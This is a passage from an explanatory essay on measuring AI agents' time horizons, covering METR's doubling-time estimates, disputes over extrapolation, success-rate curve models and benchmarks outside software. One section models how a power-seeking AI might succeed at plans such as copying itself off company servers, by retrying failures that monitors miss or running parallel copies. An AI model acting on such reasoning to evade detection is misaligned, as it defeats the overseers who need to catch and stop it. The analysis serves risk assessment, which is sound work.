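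METR's intervals widened relative to its estimates as models improved, and narrowed when it added more long tasks. The upper bound for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less than twice the estimate. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was 4.4 times the estimate on the original suite, and 2.3 times after METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Models then improved again, and in May 2026 METR issued its warning about horizons above 16 hours on the same day it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

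More long tasks would fix this, but they are expensive. At METR's hourly rates, a professional's attempt at a 40-hour task costs $2,000 to $4,000 before bonuses, and METR wants several successes per task. Work of that length also usually depends on colleagues, customers or earlier decisions, which makes it hard to turn into a self-contained test with an automatic score.

### The November 2026 report

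METR published its next suite on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth each year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, where the aim is to make something such as a program run as well as possible, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

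Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Others are open-ended and require the kind of judgement AI researchers use. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The 27-hour figure applies only to the checkable tasks.

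The report's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and the new tasks show why. For the longest tasks, METR has to rely on estimates of how long people would need. Where models beat the people tested, human results can no longer serve as a pass mark for telling a good model from a better one. On the open-ended tasks, an expert has to read and score each answer, and the scale may have only a few grades. METR's reviewers rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". These ratings show progress but can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, who worked on the report, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

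The gap between the two kinds of task may result from how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. This works best when a program can check the answer immediately, as in coding and mathematics, and works poorly when success is hard to define or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. METR measures its horizon on the kind of task where this training should help most. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

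The two headline numbers, 3.6 months and 27 hours, appear to disagree. METR put the best horizon at about an hour in March 2025, so reaching 27 hours by November 2026 took

$$\log_2 \frac{27}{1} \approx 4.75 \text{ doublings}, \qquad \frac{20 \text{ months}}{4.75} \approx 4.2 \text{ months each.}$$

Doubling every 3.6 months for 20 months would have produced a horizon of 47 hours.

The 4.2-month figure uses only the first and last measurements, while a fitted trend uses every model it covers, and individual models lie above or below it. If the March 2025 model was 30% above the trend line and the latest one 25% below it, the line would rise from 46 minutes to about 36 hours, a doubling time of 3.6 months. Those deviations are small compared with the confidence intervals in the table above. "About an hour" and "up to 27 hours" are also rounded figures, and the fit may start in a different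 month from the comparison.

Joining points from different suites is even riskier. The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 comes from the January suite, while the 27-hour figure in November comes from the harder one. Joining them would imply a doubling time of nearly eight months, which looks like a sharp slowdown, but the previous change of suite had moved GPT-4's horizon by more than half.

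### The dispute over extrapolation

METR draws its trend lines as exponentials, in which every doubling takes the same time. An exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. If such a curve is fitted only to its early part, tiny changes in the data can produce very different ceilings.

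But METR made that comparison before most of the recent fast growth. When it refitted the whole series in January 2026, the exponential fit was slightly worse than before.

Other forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the last, which they call superexponential growth. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and every later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doubling times add up to 3.6/(1 − 0.9) = 36 months, and the horizon becomes infinite in three years. An infinite horizon would mean that extra length no longer lowered an agent's chance of success below one half. Forecasters who expect superexponential growth often argue that a two-year project requires few skills that a one-year project doesn't, so later doublings should be easier than earlier ones.

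*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used a superexponential curve. It also relied on AI systems speeding up the research that produces their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of this speedup. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works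 at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

This evidence is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and the public argument relies mainly on an index of general capability, not time horizons. Mowshowitz concedes that one could argue the public models alone show a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

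People who expect a slowdown often point to reinforcement learning. Until recently it used a small share of companies' computing power, so they could increase it very quickly. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as their total computing power. On this view, the fast growth in task length since 2024 is a one-off gain. Greenblatt's observations from August 2025 fit this only partly. Companies had by then scaled up reinforcement learning a great deal, and progress had sped up somewhat, but without a very large jump.

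Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to the extrapolations on different grounds. Automatic scoring favours clear-cut tasks, and Naam cites data from inside OpenAI and Google in which AI handles far shorter pieces of real work and improves more slowly than the forecasts imply. This is a serious objection to reading a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of ordinary research work, but it doesn't show that growth on METR's own tasks has slowed. Naam compares the company data with *AI 2027* and with horizons that others inferred from a general capability index, so the gap includes any error in that inference.

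METR's measurements are not yet precise enough to show whether growth is exponential or superexponential. For example, two series could both double five times in about 20 months, one with every doubling taking 4.1 months and the other with a first doubling of five months and each later one taking 10% less time than the one before. Their horizons would never differ by more than about 25% during that period, while METR's confidence intervals for recent models allow errors of a factor of two. A slowdown to the old seven-month doubling time would be easier to detect, because the horizon would be half of what a 3.6-month doubling time predicts within about seven and a half months.

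The dispute makes a fairly small difference to near-term forecasts. Starting from 27 hours, the horizon would reach 160 hours, roughly a working month, around August 2027 at the present rate and around May 2028 if the doubling time returned to seven months. It would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in autumn 2028 and mid-2030 respectively. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, it would reach 2,000 hours in spring 2028.

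### How earlier extrapolations turned out

Measured task length has grown faster than METR's original trend of one doubling every seven months. Starting from one hour in March 2025, that trend gives about 7 hours in November 2026, but the measured figure was nearly four times that. The rate METR estimated in January 2026 for models since 2023, one doubling every 131 days, gives 25 hours from the same starting point, while the 89-day doubling time for models since 2024 gives well over 100 hours.

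The success of the 131-day doubling time is less impressive than it looks, because METR had calculated it partly from the 2025 results. If we start instead from Claude Opus 4.5's 5 hours and 20 minutes in November 2025, a 131-day doubling time gives about 37 hours a year later, and a seven-month doubling time gives 17 or 18. The actual figure of 27 hours is between the two, but METR measured it on different tasks, which makes the comparison less certain.

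The superexponential curve in *AI 2027* rose too fast in its first year, reaching a horizon of four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025. In August, METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes. A commenter replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, called this strong evidence against the curve and doubted that any model would close an eightfold gap by December. None seems to have come close. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about an hour, if the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons was the same as GPT-5's.

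Greenblatt had also taken seriously the arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which could have led to an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon that month was a little over two hours.

In 2026 the errors went the other way. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote for the AI Futures Project that agentic coding had progressed faster than they expected. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. By August they had become less willing to rely on the horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. In November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*,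 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI's contribution to research speed was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, even though the scenario's horizon curve was too high.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again* recounts its author's prediction from early 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. About a month later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours, and the author gave up on the forecast because it looked much too low. In late November, the measured figure was 27 hours, close to the original forecast.

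## Why the required success rate changes the result

An agent with a 27-hour time horizon should fail about half of its attempts at 27-hour tasks. Few employers would accept that failure rate from a person, and a single failure would end some plans to gain power. If the agent must succeed 80% of the time, its horizon is about a fifth as long. At 99%, it falls to minutes or possibly seconds, depending on the shape of a part of the success curve where METR has little data.

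### Horizons at 50% and 80%

METR uses 50% as its main success threshold because it is the easiest rate to estimate robustly, as Toby Ord explains in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. At very high success rates, failures are too rare for a reliable estimate. An agent with a true success rate of 99% has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure, and one with a rate of 98% has a 13% chance. A perfect record over 100 runs is therefore weak evidence of which agent produced it, although one fails twice as often as the other.

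METR also calculates horizons at 80%. Figures for four models show the size of the gap:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 7.6 |

The first three rows come from METR's original suite. The 42-minute figure comes from a METR researcher's comment on a blog post, apparently about Opus 4.5 and the January 2026 suite.

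Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 204 days instead of every 207. A stricter threshold therefore delays the trend but barely changes its slope. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon and both double every seven months, agents 14 months from now should complete 80% of the time the tasks that today's agents complete half the time.

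The ratio in the table rises from about 4 to nearly 8 in newer models, which may be mostly noise rather than a sign that they are less consistent for their ability. METR fits a separate slope for each model, and the slope determines the ratio. Nguyen and Fithian found that using the same slope for all models, which gives them all the same ratio, predicted results on unseen tasks better by 11 of their 12 measures. The table's figures also predate METR's March 2026 correction, which made the curves steeper and so lowered the ratios.

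Small differences between the 80% horizons of 2025 models mean even less. The horizons of 15, 20 and 25 minutes in the table all fall between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian estimate that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. A slight change in an agent's success rate can therefore change its horizon a lot.

### Ord's half-life model

Estimating an agent's 99% horizon from its 80% horizon requires a theory of how success falls with task length. To work out what a horizon could mean, Ord starts by asking why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't do a 16-hour task, which looks like two eight-hour tasks in a row.

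Ord's answer borrows from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. Suppose the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of task length, however far it has already got. This chance is its hazard rate. If the agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. A radioactive atom behaves the same way, and so the agent's 50% horizon works like a half-life:

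$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task length and *h* is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. To find the horizon for any other success rate, one solves for *t*:

$$t = h \log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, *h*, because log₂(1/0.8) is 0.322. As a check, the chance of succeeding at three stretches of work in a row, at 80% each, is 0.8³, or 51%. The 90% horizon is 0.152*h*, about a seventh of *h*, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145*h*, about one sixty-ninth. Each further "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by roughly ten.

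Ord drew this curve over METR's results for six agents and judged that it fit about as well as METR's logistic curve, better for some agents and worse for others. His curve has one adjustable number per agent instead of two. It predicted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon would be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR had measured 0.25, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error.

If the model is right, agents may fail at long tasks because such tasks consist of many subtasks in sequence, the agent must succeed at all of them, and it rarely recovers from a mistake. These conditions would produce a constant hazard rate. An agent that noticed its errors and revised its plan should therefore do better on long tasks than the model predicts. But Ord compared the curves by eye and called the evidence only suggestive.

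### Evidence that the hazard rate falls

In February 2026 Ord gave up the hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the next simplest model in survival analysis:

$$p = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

When *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. When *k* is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task gets longer, and when *k* is above 1, it rises, as it does for people in old age. A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, so a better fit alone would have proved little. Ord was convinced because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model.

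Most of the estimates of *k* were around 0.6, and they hardly changed as models improved. Newer models had longer horizons because their hazard rate was lower at every length, while the shape of the curve stayed about the same. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a more human-like *k*, which would have explained its long 50% horizon and mediocre 80% horizon, and was puzzled that it didn't.

For the people METR timed, *k* was about 0.37. Ord had already noticed that their success rate fell unusually slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would do better on much longer tasks and worse on much shorter ones.

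Ord suggested two possible explanations for the apparent fall in the human hazard rate. People may correct their mistakes while agents don't, or the fall may come from METR combining people of different ability in one curve. Even if each person's hazard rate is constant, the combined rate appears to fall because the weaker people drop out of the results as tasks get longer.

Mixing easy and hard tasks has the same effect on an agent's curve. Suppose an agent's hazard rate is constant within each task, with a half-life of 30 hours on half of the tasks and 3 hours on the rest. It succeeds at 56% of six-hour tasks overall. If a single constant hazard rate applied to all tasks, that would imply 31% at 12 hours and 10% at 24 hours, but the agent would score 41% and 29%, because by 24 hours nearly all its successes are on the easier kind of task.

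METR's data can't easily separate these explanations. They record whether an agent passed each task and how long the task takes a person, but not where in the task the agent went wrong. The "falling hazard rate" comes from comparing short tasks with long ones, and it could appear whether or not agents ever recover from errors.

### An agent with a 27-hour horizon

The choice of curve makes little difference near a 50% success rate but a large one elsewhere. The table shows what the 27-hour horizon reported by Kinniment and colleagues implies under the half-life model, a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6, and METR's logistic curve. The logistic column is based on an assumed slope of 0.6, which makes the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon, consistent with the gap Kwa and colleagues reported.

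| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic, *b* = 0.6 | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 hours | 342 hours | 200 hours |
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 5.4 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 2.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 8 minutes | 84 seconds |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 33 seconds | 2 seconds |

At 80% the longest estimate is about twice the shortest, but at 99% it is 17 times the shortest. Hamilton's fits to real models differed even more than the last two columns do. The Weibull curve gave a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the logistic curve did. The logistic curve fit the data slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seems more plausible before considering the data. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

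The 50% figure is also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. An error in the 50% figure would carry through to every other row of the table.

Rapid growth makes the choice of curve less important for forecasts. If horizons double every 3.6 months and the curves keep their shape, the 99% horizon will reach 27 hours in about 22 months on the half-life model, 28 months on the logistic curve and three years on the Weibull curve. At the old seven-month doubling time, it would take between three and a half and six years. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured a trend at 99%.

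### Broken tasks and wrong labels

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and it is hard to design short tasks and measure how long people take to complete them. A few faulty tasks could also ruin the estimate. If 2% of short tasks have a bug that makes them impossible, even a perfect agent scores 98% on them and appears to have no 99% horizon. At a 50% threshold, the same bugs would hardly matter. Kwa and colleagues conclude that measuring horizons at success rates of 95% and above requires a very large set of tasks with almost no scoring or labeling errors.

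In a small sample, a single failed run can greatly change the estimated horizons. In the earlier example of an invented agent, one failed four-minute run raised the 50% horizon from about 6 hours to 19 hours. The same failure, perhaps caused by a server crash, would cut the agent's 99% horizon from 12 minutes to 13 seconds.

Errors in task length cause a similar problem. If METR labels a three-hour task as a ten-minute one, every failure on it counts as a failure on a short task, which lowers the horizon at high success rates.

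The blog post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because tasks of equal length vary so much in difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a typical one-hour task, 98% of the time on an easy one and 20% of the time on a hard one. If the three kinds are equally common, its average success rate is 66%, because the hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. At a 50% threshold the two effects cancel, so the horizon isn't overstated.

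The post estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes on typical tasks and 48 seconds on randomly drawn tasks, while METR's figure was 15 minutes. A METR researcher replied that METR's curve already includes every run on every task of a given length, easy or hard. The post's author then withdrew the claim that METR had measured only typical tasks. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. They suspected that the post's model had treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. For the best model then available, the competing estimates ranged from about an eighth of METR's figure to twice it.

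### Which success rate matters for power-seeking

The success rate a power-seeking AI system needs depends on what happens when it fails. If it fails to find a flaw in a piece of software, it may lose only time, but a failed attempt to copy itself off a company's servers could lead people to shut it down.

If a plan has ten independent steps and any failure is detected and ends the attempt, an agent that succeeds at each step half the time completes the plan about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it completes the plan 11% of the time, and at 99% it does so 90% of the time. For such a plan, the relevant measure is the 99% horizon, which is very uncertain, and the 50% horizon is nearly irrelevant.

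If the agent can tell whether each step worked, it may also be able to try each step up to five times without being noticed. When each attempt succeeds half the time, the agent then gets through a step with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. This raises its chance of completing all ten steps from 0.1% to 73% with no improvement in its horizon.

Most plans would fall somewhere between these cases. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that people notice a failed attempt and put a stop to the whole effort. If the agent keeps trying until it either succeeds or is stopped, its overall chance of success is

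$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)d}$$

| Success per attempt | Every failure noticed | 1 in 10 noticed | 1 in 100 noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 80% | 80% | 98% | 99.8% |

An agent that succeeds at one attempt in ten, but can keep trying because people rarely notice its failures, is more likely to eventually succeed than an agent that succeeds at eight in ten but gets only one attempt. So for plans that allow retries, the relevant success rates may be below 50%, where the estimates also diverge. For the agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the 10% horizon is 90 hours under the half-life model and 342 hours under the logistic curve.

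An agent could also often make several attempts for less than the price of one human attempt. Kwa and colleagues calculated that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged.

Parallel copies work like retries when one success is enough. If twenty copies each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. But if one detection ends the effort, extra copies add to the risk. With 100 copies that each have a 1% chance of being caught, the chance that at least one is caught is 63%.

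These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but in METR's data they often aren't. Tasks near GPT-5's horizon split about evenly into ones it always passed, ones it always failed and ones it sometimes passed. If it succeeds half the time on the last group, its overall success rate is 50%. If attempts were independent, ten attempts at that rate would produce at least one success on 99.9% of tasks. The actual limit is about 67%, because retries don't help with the tasks it always fails.

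Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. When a model attempted a task several times, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, while about 60% would be expected if the attempts were independent. Switching to a different model may not help much either, since Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models in which tasks they complete.

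The agent must also recognise its successes. Otherwise, making ten attempts and picking one at random is no better than making one. An imperfect check helps a strong agent much more than a weak one. Suppose the check passes every correct result and one in ten wrong ones. If half of the agent's attempts are correct, 91% of the results that pass are correct, but if only 5% are, most of the results that pass are wrong.

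Detection may not be independent either. Copies of one model tend to behave alike, so a monitor that misses or catches a mistake in one copy may do the same in the others.

Benchmark failure rates are weak evidence of *d*, the chance of being noticed and stopped. A METR run can fail just because the agent exhausts its budget or narrowly misses a target score. Two agents with the same 80% horizon could differ greatly in how often their failures would alert anyone. That difference could also affect whether an agent tries to seek power, since on Carlsmith's account it does so only if this looks better than its alternatives given the chance of failure.

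## Task length outside software

Nearly all the time horizons discussed so far describe work in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, because such tasks are easy to run, time and score, unlike a sales negotiation or a shift on a hospital ward. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so an agent might complete a day's programming and still fail at some other task that takes a person a minute.

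The power-seeking argument depends on skills such as persuasion and strategy as well as programming. The further the trend in task length extends to other kinds of work, the more relevant results on long software tasks are to the argument.

### METR's 2025 survey

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from public scores on nine existing benchmarks, without running new tests. Many of the benchmarks had no proper human timings, so METR improvised:

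| Domain | Benchmark | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | Average of two experts' times |
| Competition mathematics | MATH | Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself and got 24 of 28 questions right |
| Harder competition mathematics | Mock AIME | A three-hour exam divided among 15 questions, with the longest assumed to take five times as long as the shortest |
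| Competitive programming | LiveCodeBench | Kwa's own typical times from practising for job interviews: 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems |
| Computer use | OSWorld | Length of human demonstrations, raised by 38% because people succeeded only 72% of the time |
| Driving | Tesla's self-driving software | Distance between driver interventions, converted at assumed speeds |

METR could estimate both the horizon and the slope of the success curve for benchmarks with separate scores for easy and hard tasks. When a benchmark had only an overall score, METR assumed a slope of about 0.6, the average on its own software suite, and solved for the horizon that would produce that score. The assumed slope strongly affects the estimate when scores are far from 50%. If a benchmark has equal numbers of 1-, 4- and 16-minute tasks and an agent passes 80% of them, a slope of 0.6 gives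 a horizon of 27 minutes, which is longer than any task in the benchmark. A slope of 1.2 gives 16 minutes, and a slope of 0.3 gives nearly two hours.

Based on this rough data, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, competition mathematics and programming, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. METR's software tasks were in the middle of this group. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast, which put computer use about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, doubling its horizon about every 20 months. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

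Some of these tests have since become too easy for the best models. METR suggested FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, for future work because it had a much higher ceiling, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's model now scores 98% on Tier 4 of that benchmark. High scores make a horizon harder to estimate. On GPQA Diamond, METR found that the best models did hardly any worse on questions that took experts longer, so there was no reliable estimate of the question length at which their success would fall to 50%.

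### Tasks that take longer without getting harder

METR had to leave video out of its main comparison. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, its success rate would fall below half only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes, or 17 hours. That would be an absurd horizon for a 2024 model, especially since a person can skip through a video and answer much faster than it plays.

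Long videos may just contain more irrelevant footage, so METR used a benchmark that records how much of each video is needed to answer the question. It ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 3,000 questions. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the true effect could be zero.

METR suspects that questions about longer videos don't require more steps. A question might ask the model to compare two moments, which is still one comparison whether they are a minute or an hour apart. In programming, a longer task usually has more parts that all have to work. If this explanation is right, task length can indicate planning only where longer tasks contain more steps that depend on one another. METR excluded a benchmark when doubling the task length raised the odds of failure by less than a factor of 1.28 for more than half of the models.

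### Computer use

OSWorld, the main computer-use benchmark in METR's survey, consists of simple tasks with a median human time of about 112 seconds. People completed about 73% of them, while the best systems managed a little over 40% when the research group Epoch AI compared them. OSWorld's creators examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than three quarters. The agents had often written detailed, correct steps and then missed the button. METR quotes the creators' description of this as "strong planning but weak execution capabilities". METR wasn't sure that clicking fully explained the poor results, because agents also did badly on a web benchmark where they could read a page's underlying structure.

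This kind of failure complicates the power-seeking argument. A two-minute horizon would suggest that these agents could barely plan, but many of them may have failed only because of poor aim. Better vision could then lengthen their horizon many times over without improving their planning.

Models have become much better at computer use since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on a newer version of the benchmark, OSWorld 2.0, taking about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. A horizon is measured in human working time, so these model times can't be converted into one. At one doubling every four months, a two-minute horizon in March 2025 would have grown to about an hour by November 2026. That is at least plausible, since a task that takes a model 40 minutes would probably take a person more than two, though the model could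 also just be slow.

### Cybersecurity

Hacking has the best-documented horizon outside general software work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on self-contained tasks that require finding and exploiting security weaknesses. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two models it tested later, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above even the faster trend.

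AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, so that results stay comparable over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that a horizon can't be calculated. Even with it, Mythos Preview completed all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, so the suite can no longer measure how far ahead of the trend the newest models are. Leaving out any one earlier model barely changes the trend, with the doubling time staying between 4.1 and 5 months.

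AISI used METR's data to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks at the same success rate and over nearly the same period. The agreement is encouraging but limited evidence of a general trend, because hacking is closely related to programming and METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks.

AISI also runs two cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to attack from an initial foothold. One has 32 steps, and AISI says both require sustained planning and execution. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step range in six of ten attempts and was the first model to complete the other, in three of ten. The ranges test planning more directly than a horizon does, because the agent has to use what it gains at one step to reach the next. But nobody was defending the networks, and AISI doesn't calculate horizons from the ranges because there are only two.

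### Professional and freelance work

Some newer benchmarks test office and creative work instead of code. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared three of them:

| Benchmark | Work | Tasks | Average human time | Grading | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | 480 | 2 hours | An AI model checks the answer against a list of required facts | 30% |
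| GDPval | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 1,320 | 7 hours | Experts compare the result with a professional's | 74% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly design, video and audio | 240 | 29 hours | Experts compare the result with a professional's | 4% |

Models did far better on GDPval than on APEX-Agents, even though GDPval's tasks take people more than three times as long, which suggests that length is not the main source of difficulty. The two benchmarks use different scoring, and APEX-Agents uses tasks deliberately made hard for models. It also hides the useful documents among files from unrelated projects, while GDPval supplies only what the task requires.

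On GDPval, experts judged the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro better than a professional's on 60% of tasks and equally good on 14%, for a score of 74%. If two equally skilled professionals also tied on 14% of tasks, each would win 43% and score 57%, so the model was already ahead of the professionals by this measure. OpenAI published no GDPval result for its later model GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026).

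A win rate combines tasks of every length in one number, so it doesn't measure a time horizon. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark take under seven hours. An agent that matches professionals on all of those tasks and none of the longer ones scores 50%, and so does an agent that matches them on half the tasks at every length. Only the first agent has a meaningful horizon, which is seven hours.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. One project, a 3D model and animations of a set of earbuds, took the freelancer 60 hours. A few huge projects raise the average, but the median is about 11.5 hours and $200, according to Scale. The automation rate is the share of projects on which at least two of three reviewers judge the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. Scale Labs reports that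 reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time. Two people who each rejected 97% of projects at random would agree about as often, so this figure is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) put the best agent's automation rate at 2.5%. Within eight months, the best rate had risen to 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved that rate, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The new set-up also helped, because agents now have up to 24 hours per project instead of one, and a second agent criticises their work until it accepts the result. Fable 5 also had three times the other models' budget because it costs more to run. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% with a much longer time limit and better software than the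 first agents had, so much of the later increase probably came from better models.

The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons from these results and gave up. Success rates were flat or rose slightly for projects that took people longer. Models failed at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, and took minutes to finish some digital art that would have taken a person hours.

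A horizon calculated from these data would be misleading. If project lengths follow a log-normal distribution with the median and average above, and the slope is METR's usual 0.6, then a 15.8% success rate corresponds to a horizon of about one hour. The formula then predicts that Fable 5 completes half of the one-hour projects and about 3% of the 60-hour ones. If success did not depend on project length, it would complete around 16% of both.

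Length may matter so little here because a 60-hour project is often long for reasons that have little to do with planning. Brand and Burnham think multimedia projects involve a lot of fiddly details. An agent that can't properly inspect a 3D model will fail whether the project is short or long. In one floor-plan project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model and an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, that didn't match the model.

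All three benchmarks also leave much of the planning to people. People have already decided what the client needs, collected the materials and written the instructions, and the agent can't ask questions. Brand and Burnham expect that even agents with near-perfect scores would mainly shift people's time toward planning, delegating and checking the results.

### Tasks that no person has completed

Human time also fails as a measure for open problems, because METR calculates a task's length from people's successful attempts and nobody has solved an open problem. In 2026, AI helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, including some that OpenAI credits to GPT-6 Astra.

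Failed attempts at an unsolved problem give at most a lower bound on its length. Suppose mathematicians have spent 10,000 hours on a problem without solving it. A hundred people may each have spent 100 hours on the same dead ends, and the eventual proof might need only a short argument that nobody had thought of. The total therefore doesn't establish that the problem is a 10,000-hour task, which an agent with a 27-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 should solve about 0.6% of the time.

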